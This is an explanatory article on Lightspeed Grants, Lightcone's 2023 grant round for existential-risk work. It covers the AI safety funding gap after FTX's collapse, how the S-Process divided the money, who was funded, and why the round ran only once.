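# Lightspeed Grants and the AI Safety Funding Gap after FTX

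## What did the collapse of FTX do to funding for AI safety?

Lightspeed Grants was a single round of grants for work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the web forum LessWrong, organised it in mid-2023, and most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The round opened about seven months after the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy ended the FTX Future Fund, which in less than a year had become one of the largest funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. People commonly describe Lightspeed as a stopgap for the lost funding. Judging that description requires knowing how much was lost, and people quote amounts from a few million dollars to several hundred million a year, depending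 on what they are counting.

Very few organisations paid for AI safety in 2022. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) estimates that it spent about $73 million on AI safety that year. The Future Fund came second, with about $32 million awarded by the start of August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that runs mostly on Tallinn's money, gave about $7 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that specialised in small grants, gave about $5 million, some of which came from Open Philanthropy. By these figures, which come from grant databases and exclude company safety teams and academic funding, the Future Fund supplied a little over a quarter of the total. The sums are small compared with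 the $400 million that Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, donated in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

### The Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, supplied most of the foundation's money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh made major contributions. In the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a team of four under Nick Beckstead said they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion. AI was one of the fund's many interests, which also included pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

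The team had four people, too few to look closely at a billion dollars' worth of proposals, and it treated 2022 as a test of ways to give money away fast. It ran a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 proposals, and funded 69 of them, about 4 percent, for roughly $26 million. It also tried regranting, giving more than 100 chosen people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to make grants on their own judgement. The team checked each grant these regrantors proposed for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and mostly deferred to them on whether the project was good. Finally, the staff found and made a small number of large grants themselves, 25 of which accounted for $73 million.

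By the end of June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were in the "Artificial Intelligence" category. They totaled $20 million, or 15 percent of the money, which was less than went to either effective altruism ($34 million) or biological risk and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). The category is an imperfect measure of AI safety funding because some grants in other categories, such as those for training and talent, probably helped AI safety researchers too.

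Of the Future Fund's 76 AI grants, regrantors made 60, worth $11 million, and the open call produced 15, worth $5 million. The remaining grant, of around $4 million, came from the fund's staff. The regrantors' largest grant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of a language model. Most of the others were small. One researcher got $37,500 for AI safety work, another got $42,600 for salary and computing, and more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. The Future Fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects their regrantors found. When the fund collapsed, AI safety lost a network of people who could approve small projects, in addition to the money.

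The fund reported $160 million in awards by 1 September 2022, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). An award did not mean that money had been paid, and some awards were not gifts. Our World in Data, a research publisher to which the fund had pledged $7.5 million, turned the offer down after doing its own checks and received no money.

### November 2022

The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for it (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The companies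 had misused their customers' money, and Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2024).

Grantees still waiting for money now had a promise from a fund with no staff and a bankrupt backer. Grants paid in instalments could stop partway through. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, then learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold.

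Grantees who had already received their money also worried about clawback. After a bankruptcy, the people who manage what is left of the company (its "estate") can try to recover payments it made before it failed, in order to repay creditors. A charity that had spent an FTX grant on salaries in good faith could still face a demand to return it.

The best-documented case is Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the LTFF. It announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that its British and American arms had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That is more than would be suggested by McAleese's overview, which says that gifts made after 11 August 2022 had to be returned. The American arm paid most of the money, and Law360's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable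 Donations* reported the request for a Delaware judge to approve the deal.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, pointed out the court papers on the Effective Altruism Forum, and commenters under Habryka's post went through the terms. The estate recovered all of the American arm's 2022 money and in return dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Its lawyers also told the court that suing many of the smaller groups to which Effective Ventures had passed money on would cost more than it was worth. That was some comfort to a researcher with a $40,000 grant, though hardly a guarantee. (Lightcone had taken FTX money too, and the estate later sued it.)

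Very little of the settlement was AI safety money. By one commenter's reading, most of the American sum had gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and about $750,000 had gone to the LTFF. The fear of clawbacks probably affected AI safety more than the clawbacks themselves, because it made people reluctant to spend money they already had.

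### How other funders responded

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it was about to receive many applications from people who did. Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new "longtermist" commitments, which he expected to last about a month. Longtermist grants are aimed at the long-run future, and at Open Philanthropy they covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Existing commitments stood, and urgent grants that looked clearly good could still go through.

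A funder's bar is the lowest estimated value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. If a large funder disappears and its grantees apply to another, the second funder has more applications to choose from, so it must raise its bar and reject a larger share. Karnofsky said FTX was only part of the problem. The fall in Meta's share price had also shrunk Open Philanthropy's capital, and the number of people seeking longtermist grants had already been growing.

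In a separate call, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees affected by FTX's collapse, including those who had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It said it would judge these projects by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and might reject a sizeable fraction. It also declined to insure grantees against clawback. Five months later, a reader asked under the announcement how much Open Philanthropy had paid out through the call, and got no answer there.

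Other emergency money was scarce. Nonlinear, a small organisation that funds AI safety work, offered quick bridging grants to Future Fund grantees who could get by on less than $10,000. An AI safety microgrant round open that month had $6,000 in total.

Open Philanthropy lifted its pause around the end of December. To set the new bar, its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, together with some by FTX-linked funders, and asked how far down the list they could fund each year without running out of capital too soon. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy". In January 2023 Open Philanthropy reported that between 40 and 70 percent of its own recent longtermist money would have cleared the new bar, with 55 percent as a reasonable guess. Applicants faced a much stricter funder, even though Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist giving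 to hold steady or rise.

### Three gaps

People use "funding gap" for at least three different quantities when discussing AI safety funding after FTX's collapse, and a figure for one does not measure another.

The biggest loss was the giving that people had expected. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and a co-author, 2023) put it at "several hundreds of millions" of dollars a year, compared with what they had expected a year earlier. This rough estimate covers every cause the Future Fund supported, and it fits the fund's pace of $160 million in about six months, or $320 million a year. No reliable figure exists for the AI safety part. Applying the 15 percent share from June to that pace gives a little under $50 million a year, while extending McAleese's $32 million to a full year gives more than $75 million. Both calculations assume that the fund would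 have continued as it began, with money that turned out not to be Bankman-Fried's to give.

Actual spending is a useful check on those expectations. The table sets McAleese's 2022 figures beside the 2023 figures in McAleese's January 2025 update.

| Funder | AI safety spending, 2022 | AI safety spending, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M | $46M |
| FTX Future Fund | $32M (to 1 August) | none |
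| SFF | $7M | $30M (including Lightspeed Grants) |
| LTFF | $5M | $4.3M |
| Total | $117M | about $80M |

Total funding fell by about $37 million, close to what the Future Fund had contributed. The three remaining funders together gave nearly as much in 2023 as in 2022, because SFF's increase made up for most of Open Philanthropy's decline. That decline is weak evidence of a lasting cut, because Open Philanthropy often makes large multi-year grants, which cause its annual totals to fluctuate.

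There is no reliable total for the grants that the Future Fund promised but never paid. The resigning team wrote that there were "many" but gave no sum. The $160 million in awards reported in September is an upper limit for the unpaid total up to that date, and the true figure must be well below it, given how much Effective Ventures alone had received and later had to return. For AI safety, the upper limit is McAleese's figure of $32 million for awards up to 1 August. McAleese warned that this figure could overstate what grantees received, because some promised grants were never paid. These limits exclude later awards, which nobody seems to have counted.

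The third gap consists of good projects that went without money in 2023. There is no figure for the whole field, and the best one available comes from a single fund, the LTFF. In August 2023 EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, estimated that the fund could usefully spend $1 million a month, even at the higher bar it had adopted after FTX, and would take in about $360,000. That left $640,000 a month of projects that the LTFF's managers wanted to fund and could not. Linch (2023), a fund manager there, added a share of running costs and arrived at a shortfall of $4.1 million over six months. Between half and two-thirds of the LTFF's grant money went to AI safety in these years, so AI safety's part of the $640,000 monthly gap was perhaps $320,000 to $430,000.

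The people reading the applications thought the shortage was real. Lawrence Chan, who had just assessed a batch of AI safety proposals for the LTFF, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the budget allowed. Habryka, also a manager at the fund, ranked the next $1.3 million in donations among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many graduates of a training programme for alignment researchers were applying at once for money to continue their work. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, whom Skoglund and the co-author quote, had written in July, based mostly on word of mouth, that grantmakers' complaints had shifted from a lack of good projects to a lack of money.

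It is harder to say how much of this FTX caused. Linch attributed much of the drop in donations to the crash and to the competition for donors it had created among other organisations. But technology shares and cryptocurrencies had also done badly, and Open Philanthropy had just replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer to match other people's donations two to one. The shortage eased quickly. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more.

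Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety in September 2023. That grantmaker, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the organization's AI teams did not have enough staff to evaluate every plausible application.

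## Why did Lightcone start Lightspeed Grants, and how did it divide the money?

Oliver Habryka announced Lightspeed Grants on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in early June 2023, with a budget of $5 million and a deadline of 6 July. He had been making grants for more than five years, at the LTFF and through SFF, and thought a new programme could treat applicants and donors better. He did not mention FTX in his launch post.

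Much of the post is about slow funding decisions. Habryka wrote that existing funders used needlessly complicated forms and could take months to answer, often without sending any updates. An organisation can't plan for the autumn if it doesn't know whether it will have money then. Delays are especially harmful to small experiments, because someone who ran a successful pilot might wait months for the money to run the full project.

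Donors often made the wait longer by playing what Habryka called "donor chicken", in which each holds back to see whether another will pay first. In 2014, well before FTX, the charity evaluator GiveWell described a version of this problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. Two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to give a charity all the money it needs. If either learns that the other plans to do so, they have a reason to give nothing and support something else. Neither gains by being honest with the other, and the charity can end up with no money even though both were willing to fund it.

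Habryka also thought that donors had poor options. They could fund people they knew, set up a foundation, or give to a pooled fund such as the LTFF, which would spend the money on projects they knew little about. The LTFF had also been publishing fewer explanations of its grants. He wanted donors to see the applications, choose whose judgement to trust and fund the projects directly. This seemed urgent to him because interest in the risks of AI had recently jumped, and he expected many newly worried people to look for somewhere to give. One commenter guessed that a central fundraising effort could raise at least $10 million. Habryka replied that he planned to approach more funders and would very likely get more good applications than he could pay for.

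The post said there would be "(probably) more in future rounds". Another commenter could not see how the programme differed from SFF, which had the same main funder and a similar method. Habryka replied that it was a kind of SFF spinoff, and also a way to create competition between methods of distributing money from Tallinn and others. None of its evaluators had taken part in the previous SFF round or would take part in the next, so a project that applied to both would get two independent assessments. He expected later Lightspeed rounds to move much further from SFF's model.

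### Was it a response to FTX?

The launch post doesn't support the idea that Lightspeed was a stopgap, so the evidence for it has to be circumstantial. The strongest evidence is that the same people had just organized an emergency response to FTX's collapse, and that Lightspeed made use of that response.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already had a programme of "speculation grants", which one person can approve alone and quickly. It began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. After FTX failed, Tallinn doubled the volunteers' budgets in response to what SFF called "the recent extraordinary need", as quoted in a comment on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*. In December, SFF advertised the programme in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. By then, many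 organisations had emailed to ask for fast money, and the combined budget had reached about $10 million. Lightspeed's fast grants came out of these budgets. It is unclear how much of the increase was new money, since one commenter understood it as an advance on SFF's next round.

Lightspeed also accepted individuals and projects with no charity behind them. SFF generally required a charity to receive the money, which ruled out most individuals. The Future Fund's regrantors had made many of their small grants to such people, so Lightspeed was better placed than SFF to replace that funding. That same month, Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* that funding had been "quite tight since the collapse of FTX".

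However, he was writing there about Lightcone's own budget. Lightcone needed $3 million to $6 million for the next 12 months, and two people who read a draft of the appeal were confused that an organisation about to give away $5 million was asking for donations. Habryka explained that the $5 million was not Lightcone's, and that Lightcone would only recommend to Tallinn and other funders which grants to make. In the comments he discussed how much Lightcone might owe FTX's creditors, which he put at anywhere from nothing to $4 million. Since he was willing to discuss FTX in public, embarrassment or legal caution seems an unlikely reason for leaving it out of the launch post. He also did not present the new programme as help for stranded grantees, though that would have been an easy way to attract donors.

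Tallinn's giving also followed a plan that predated the crash. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to funding grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2023 this came to $23.8 million, and he reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* that he had funded $44 million. The extra $20 million may not have been a response to FTX's collapse, since he had also exceeded his commitment in 2021, when FTX was thriving, by funding $22 million against a required $14.4 million.

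In April 2022, seven months before FTX's bankruptcy, Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that if the price of ether held up, he expected to have to count another large charitable project towards his pledge, because SFF's process "alone can't handle such amount". This also counts against the view that Lightspeed Grants was a stopgap. Tallinn was already short of ways to give his money away, so a second programme with its own evaluators would have been useful to him whether or not FTX survived, though he seems never to have said publicly why he backed this one.

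FTX came up in a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum between Habryka and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's backer. Habryka wrote that the point of Lightspeed had been "explicitly to create a product" through which funders other than Tallinn could support important causes. He was pleased that it had also made Tallinn's own giving more diverse, but that was not his main motive. Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more donors. He wrote that when FTX arrived "it felt like plurality was happening", and that once FTX was gone the subject became a fixation again. Habryka replied that it had been a mistake to think two large donors were enough, and that he had said so at the time, though he hadn't expected FTX to collapse as it did. Moskovitz had never thought two were enough either, but he had taken FTX as a sign that more donors would follow, which he no longer believed.

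Both men regretted that the field had relied on so few donors, and FTX's fall had made the danger obvious. The view that Lightspeed was a stopgap is most plausible if it means that the crash showed why such a programme was needed. But a system for bringing in many donors over many rounds is different from temporary cover for one donor's abandoned grants. Habryka's account should also be discounted somewhat, because he gave it while explaining to Moskovitz what had been lost when Open Philanthropy declined to pay for the programme. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation published by Chen, he remembered the round as "very oriented around" showing applicants that they would be treated well, and said that he now cared more about explaining the benefits to funders. The launch post includes both aims and lists the one for applicants first.

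### From applications to grants

Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million, so a single request could have used up the whole budget. Habryka wanted the form to take one or two hours, and held weekly video calls where people who tended to procrastinate could fill it in together. The round focused mainly on AI risk, new biological pathogens, better reasoning by important decision-makers, and ideas that could change how people think about the future, but other projects could apply too. Successful applicants who had no charity to receive the money could have Hack Club Bank receive it for a fee.

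About five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them, looking for good general reasoning and for people who knew many of the applicants and their referees. Their judgements went into the S-Process, short for "simulation process", which Habryka had helped to build for SFF. For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $50,000 for a researcher might be very valuable because it pays a salary, and the next $50,000 less so because it pays for an assistant. The software compares the curves to work out the order in which that evaluator would spend any sum, dollar by dollar.

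The funders then decide how much money each evaluator should direct, and the software divides it in four steps:

1. It works out what each evaluator would fund with that budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same part of a project's funding, it splits the cost between them and refunds the rest. If four evaluators each gave a project the same $1,000, each gets $750 back and the project keeps $1,000.
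3. Each evaluator's refund goes to the next projects in that evaluator's order, regardless of what the others are doing.
4. It repeats the process until the refunds are zero or very small.

Suppose evaluators A and B have $100,000 each. Both want project X to get the first $60,000, after which A prefers project Y and B prefers project Z. On the first pass, each gives $60,000 to X, then A gives the remaining $40,000 to Y and B gives it to Z. X has now received $120,000 instead of $60,000, so the evaluators split the $60,000 cost and each gets $30,000 back. A's refund goes to Y and B's goes to Z. The software then stops because no funding overlaps.

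| Stage | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | $120,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| After the refunds | $60,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| After A and B spend their refunds | $60,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Without the refunds, X would have received $120,000, twice what either evaluator wanted it to have, and Y and Z would each have received $30,000 less. SFF's version of the S-Process gets the same result by having the evaluators take turns spending (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If A and B each spend $1,000 at a time, they both fund X until it has $60,000, half from each of them. Then one funds Y and the other funds Z.

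The refunds also solve much of the problem of donor chicken. Suppose A and B are ordinary donors who both think X is the best project. A might give everything to Y, expecting B to fund X, while B gives everything to Z, expecting A to fund X. X would then get nothing. In the S-Process, A can safely put X first. If B does too, A pays only half, and if B doesn't, A pays for something A wanted to fund anyway. Neither donor gains by waiting for the other, since everyone's preferences go into the same calculation.

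A dishonest evaluator can still gain, though. If A expects B to support X and leaves it off the list, B has to pay the whole $60,000. Y then gets $100,000 instead of $70,000, and Z drops to $40,000 as a result. If B also leaves X off, X gets nothing and donor chicken returns. Habryka described this kind of gaming in the conversation with Chen, and his remedy was to let the funders decide last. They read the evaluators' reasoning, look for anyone who is avoiding an obviously good project, and can give that person less money to direct.

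Moving last also lets funders use the software to see what another $1 million would pay for before they commit it. Donors to a pooled fund usually have to trust its managers first and learn about the grants later. The arrangement is less secure for applicants, because Lightspeed's rules allowed a funder to read every evaluation and then withdraw completely. The $5 million was therefore only a plan until the end of the round.

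The calculation depends on the evaluators' judgements, so if A and B are both wrong about X, the software will give $60,000 to a bad project. Sceptics also have no vote that can stop a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that its process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. This helps unusual ideas, but it also means that one evaluator's mistake can be enough to get a project funded. Habryka called the method's assumptions "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

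The S-Process also cannot create money. A and B began with $200,000, and the three projects received a total of $200,000. If Y needed $100,000 to be worth starting, its $70,000 might do very little good. SFF's software makes such cases awkward to express because each curve must fall or stay level as funding increases, but a project like Y becomes more valuable per dollar once it has enough to begin.

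The calculation also leaves out donors outside the round. Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran at the same time in 2023 and shared many applicants. To avoid funding the same work twice, Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF used them as an input when setting its own. This was easy to arrange because Tallinn provided most of the money for both. Open Philanthropy and the LTFF had no such arrangement with Lightspeed, so an applicant to all of them could still find each funder waiting for the others.

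### Venture grants

Habryka hoped eventually to answer most applicants within two weeks, but for this round he promised a decision within 60 days. Applicants who couldn't wait could tick a box to request a venture grant, explain the urgency and get an answer within 14 days. Habryka warned that a fast answer might often be a rejection, though the application could still go through the full round.

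In this round, a venture grant needed approval from only one of SFF's speculation grantors. Tallinn had invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among others, to join SFF's programme. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson told readers that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organisations "in any way I see fit". Grantors actually have a balance in a spreadsheet, from which they can recommend grants, and never receive the money themselves. The balance rises or falls depending on how well later evaluators think they chose.

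The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives an example. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity available. SFF multiplies that figure by a number that is the same for every grantor and depends on how large Tallinn wants the programme to be. If the number is 3, Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000 to direct. If the evaluators had valued the grant at less than about $17,000, the same multiplier would have left her with a smaller budget than she started with.

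The early money counts towards whatever the project later receives. Suppose Alice's project gets $50,000 early. If the recommendation in the full round is $80,000, the project gets another $30,000. If the recommendation is only $20,000, the project keeps the $50,000, so the applicant can start work without worrying about returning the difference.

This way of rewarding grantors has a weakness, which a commenter pointed out when SFF advertised the programme in December 2022. A project might have a 10 percent chance of looking brilliant in hindsight and a serious chance of doing harm. If the software can't value a grant below zero, a grantor who backs the project could gain a much larger budget if it succeeds, but risks only the cost of the grant, however much damage the project does. About 20 grantors can each act alone, so one of them can fund the project even if the others may turn it down.

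Lightspeed adopted this system largely for convenience, since using SFF's grantors was quicker than recruiting new ones. Habryka planned to have a separate group for the next round.

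## What did the round pay for, and why was there no second one?

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. The amounts applicants asked for by default totaled about $150 million, and their maximum requests totaled about $350 million, while the announced budget was $5 million. These totals are a poor measure of need, because people ask several funders for the same money and some of the ideas are bad. Habryka's estimate from assessing applications himself is more useful. He had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used in earlier SFF and LTFF rounds, and he guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He expected the round to distribute between $5 million and $10 million.

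The total came out near the top of that range. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed Lightspeed's grants beside its own, at Tallinn's request, and Lightspeed's add up to $9,623,415 for 95 recipients. That is about 6 percent of the default requests and 3 percent of the maximum. It is also between half and two-thirds of what Habryka had judged worth funding, or between a third and a half if his guess about the undiscovered grants was right. The share of the projects he favoured that got money was probably lower, since he was one of several evaluators and the others will have backed some projects he would have turned down.

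The first tranche of money was slightly larger than the original budget. Lightcone then received a second, which it used to top up most of the first grants and reverse some of its rejections.

| | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First tranche | 68 | $5,669,156 |
| Second tranche, top-ups | 51 of the same 68 | $2,035,832 |
| Second tranche, new recipients | 27 | $1,918,427 |
| Total | 95 | $9,623,415 |

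About $450,000 of the second tranche added no new funding. Four recipients already had speculation grants from SFF or its sister organisation that were larger than the new recommendations, so they kept those grants and got nothing extra. Lightspeed therefore added closer to $9.2 million.

### Who got the money

The median grant was $54,900, and the mean was about $101,300 because a few grants were much bigger than the rest. The ten largest made up 37 percent of the money. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, received the most, $493,000 (of which $55,000 was on paper only), followed by FAR AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail, with $472,577. A project on AI safety litigation got $404,200, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates how AI systems could be misused, got $401,627. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, got $282,300 for its London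 branch.

Ten recipients got less than $10,000. A podcast on AI risk got $2,200, a survey on how to communicate about existential risk got $2,400, and a translation project got $7,300. Five grants were below the minimum request of $5,000, so the round presumably paid for only part of those projects. Eight people got exactly $1,000 more in the second tranche than in the first. This was probably software output that nobody adjusted, since an evaluator is unlikely to have decided that eight different projects each needed another $1,000.

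Most of the projects concerned AI, but the round had invited unusual ideas, and the evaluators also funded a study of war strategy ($30,000), research on vegan nutrition ($60,000) and an assistant for the philosopher Nick Bostrom ($59,200). Three projects campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development received a total of $138,900, including $20,000 for the protest group PauseAI. The LTFF, where Habryka was a fund manager, received $197,659. Lightcone received nothing from its own round, though SFF recommended $410,000 for it at the same time.

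These grants are hard to judge because, for 68 of the 95 recipients, SFF published only a short label such as "Farnik Interpretability" and left the purpose for a later Lightspeed announcement. Habryka had complained at the launch that the LTFF was explaining fewer of its grants, but an outside donor would learn even less from this list.

### Was it extra money?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) attributes all $9.6 million of the Lightspeed grants to Tallinn. It also calls him the round's "largest" funder, which implies there were others, but they can't have contributed much, because Habryka later put the whole round at around $10 million. Tallinn was also the main funder of SFF's own round that half-year. If he moved the $9.6 million from that round to Lightspeed, then Lightspeed changed who chose the grants but didn't increase total funding.

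There is some evidence that he did. SFF had forecast that it would distribute between $9 million and $21 million, and it recommended $9.16 million, near the bottom of that range. About $1.5 million of that came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The SFF and Lightspeed rounds together recommended $18.78 million, well within SFF's forecast. SFF's evaluators and funders also set their total after Lightspeed had set its amounts, so they could see which applicants needed less.

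Tallinn's total giving for 2023 suggests the opposite. He would have exceeded his pledge for the year by more than $10 million even without Lightspeed, so he wasn't using the round to meet an obligation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he may have had a private budget larger than his pledge, and he could have spent the $9.6 million through SFF or directly.

The list of recipients makes a stronger case that the round added money. Only 13 of the 95 also received something through SFF's process or its speculation grants in the same announcement. The other 82 got $6.85 million from Lightspeed, or 71 percent of the total. Some of them might have got SFF money if Lightspeed hadn't paid first, but many were individuals or informal projects, which SFF mostly could not fund. Tallinn's larger gifts would not have reached them either. A commenter under Tallinn's overview listed his ten biggest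 donations of 2023, and the smallest was $909,000, nearly twice Lightspeed's largest grant. So the round probably added less than $9.6 million to the field, but gave several dozen small projects money they would have struggled to get from Tallinn any other way.

### Was it fast?

Lightspeed had promised applicants an answer within 60 days, around the start of August, or within 14 days if they asked for a venture grant. One commenter thought "Lightspeed" should mean about 24 hours and suggested the name "Quite Fast Grants" instead.

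On 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, Lightcone emailed the more than 200 people who had asked for both a venture grant and consideration in the full round. It told them that the time for venture grants was over, that they could expect a final decision around 14 August, and that money would go out by the end of that month. At least some decisions came sooner. A Nigerian applicant who wanted to monitor wastewater for disease complained months later that he had heard nothing, and Habryka found that an email sent to the applicant on 8 August, 33 days after the deadline, had bounced.

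JJ Hepburn, who wanted Lightspeed to return, remembered it less favourably. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that decisions had come much later than expected, though still fairly quickly. He thought it unwise to name a programme after speed, which every other funder was bad at, and odd to build a fast programme on the S-Process, which can't run until it has all its inputs and so can be delayed by something small. But he found the communication much better than the LTFF's, since applicants had a date and he minded uncertainty more than waiting.

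Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood the design. He said the speed was supposed to come from venture grants, not from the S-Process, and that he knew of no faster way to make grants. According to him, everyone who asked for a venture grant had heard back within two weeks, and decisions in the main round had come on time or perhaps a week or two late.

The email of 29 July doesn't fit well with the claim about venture grants. If all 200 people already had their answer, there was little reason to tell them that the time for such grants had passed, although the email may just have been a reminder of what would happen next. The main round has the better record. Its second tranche may also explain why Hepburn and Habryka remembered the timing differently, because someone rejected in August and funded later would have found the programme slow, even if the original decision was on time.

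### Why it ran only once

No second round took place. By the time an applicant asked when it would be held, users of the betting site Manifold put the chance of one by the end of 2024 at 30 percent.

When Hepburn asked why there had been no second round, Habryka answered that "ironically one of the big bottlenecks was funding". Five evaluators had each received $20,000, and the round had taken about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it Habryka's. He valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation, though his actual salary was zero. He thought Lightcone would need roughly $500,000 a year to resume the work.

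This is about 5 percent of what the round gave away, which doesn't seem excessive for choosing among 600 requests. But the $9.6 million was for grantees, so the money to pay for choosing them had to come from somewhere else. Lightcone couldn't provide it, because it had run out of money by early 2023 and was in the red until around the third quarter, which covered most of the round.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but Habryka said it told Lightcone that it would fund only LessWrong. By Open Philanthropy's slightly broader account, it recommended $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects" and $370,000 for everything else Lightcone did. The smaller amount was an "exit grant", which gives an organisation time to adjust before a funder leaves. The larger grant came to about $1.3 million a year, while Lightcone was trying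 to raise at least $3 million for the next 12 months. Tallinn gave $1.73 million for Lightcone in 2023, more than he gave all but two other recipients on the commenter's list, but that was general support and Lightcone had many other bills.

He could presumably have found another $500,000. But SFF was already running with a similar method, and from his point of view a second programme that he funded almost entirely himself offered less than one that brought in other people's money.

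### The FTX lawsuit

Habryka also said that giving away millions of dollars "didn't combine very well with being sued by FTX". The estate had tried to contact Lightcone in 2023 and sued later, so the suit can't explain why no second round followed immediately. But throughout this time, Lightcone knew it might have to repay a large sum.

According to Habryka, Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants during 2022 and had spent or committed almost all of it before the collapse, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum for alignment researchers. The estate also demanded $1 million that FTX had put down as a deposit on a property. Habryka said this money had never belonged to Lightcone. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit then could not find anyone at FTX to return it to.

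Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000, which Habryka described as a large fraction of its assets. He said the estate rejected the offer without countering and that Lightcone would fight the case. He had also asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed.

The estate's case rests on the timing of the transfers, which all took place between March and October 2022, shortly before the bankruptcy, and on the source of the money, a company that was defrauding its customers. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same argument and noted that Effective Ventures had returned everything it received that year. One of them argued that a charity at least gets some good work out of a donation it later has to return, whereas the fraud's victims got nothing, and noted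 that the offer amounted to about 17.5 cents on the dollar.

The estate also alleged that Lightcone had ignored its messages, and Habryka admitted to ignoring some. He wrote that every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, and that he had come to think this advice was "kind of a mistake". He also thought the law was too hard on charities. A 1998 act protects some donations from clawback, but only those made by individuals. His critic replied that extending it to companies wouldn't have helped Lightcone, since the protection doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. It is unclear how the case ended.

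### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, three years after Lightspeed, Lightcone tried again under a different name. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that uses the same basic method, with a round planned every three months. Habryka expected funders to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in the first round.

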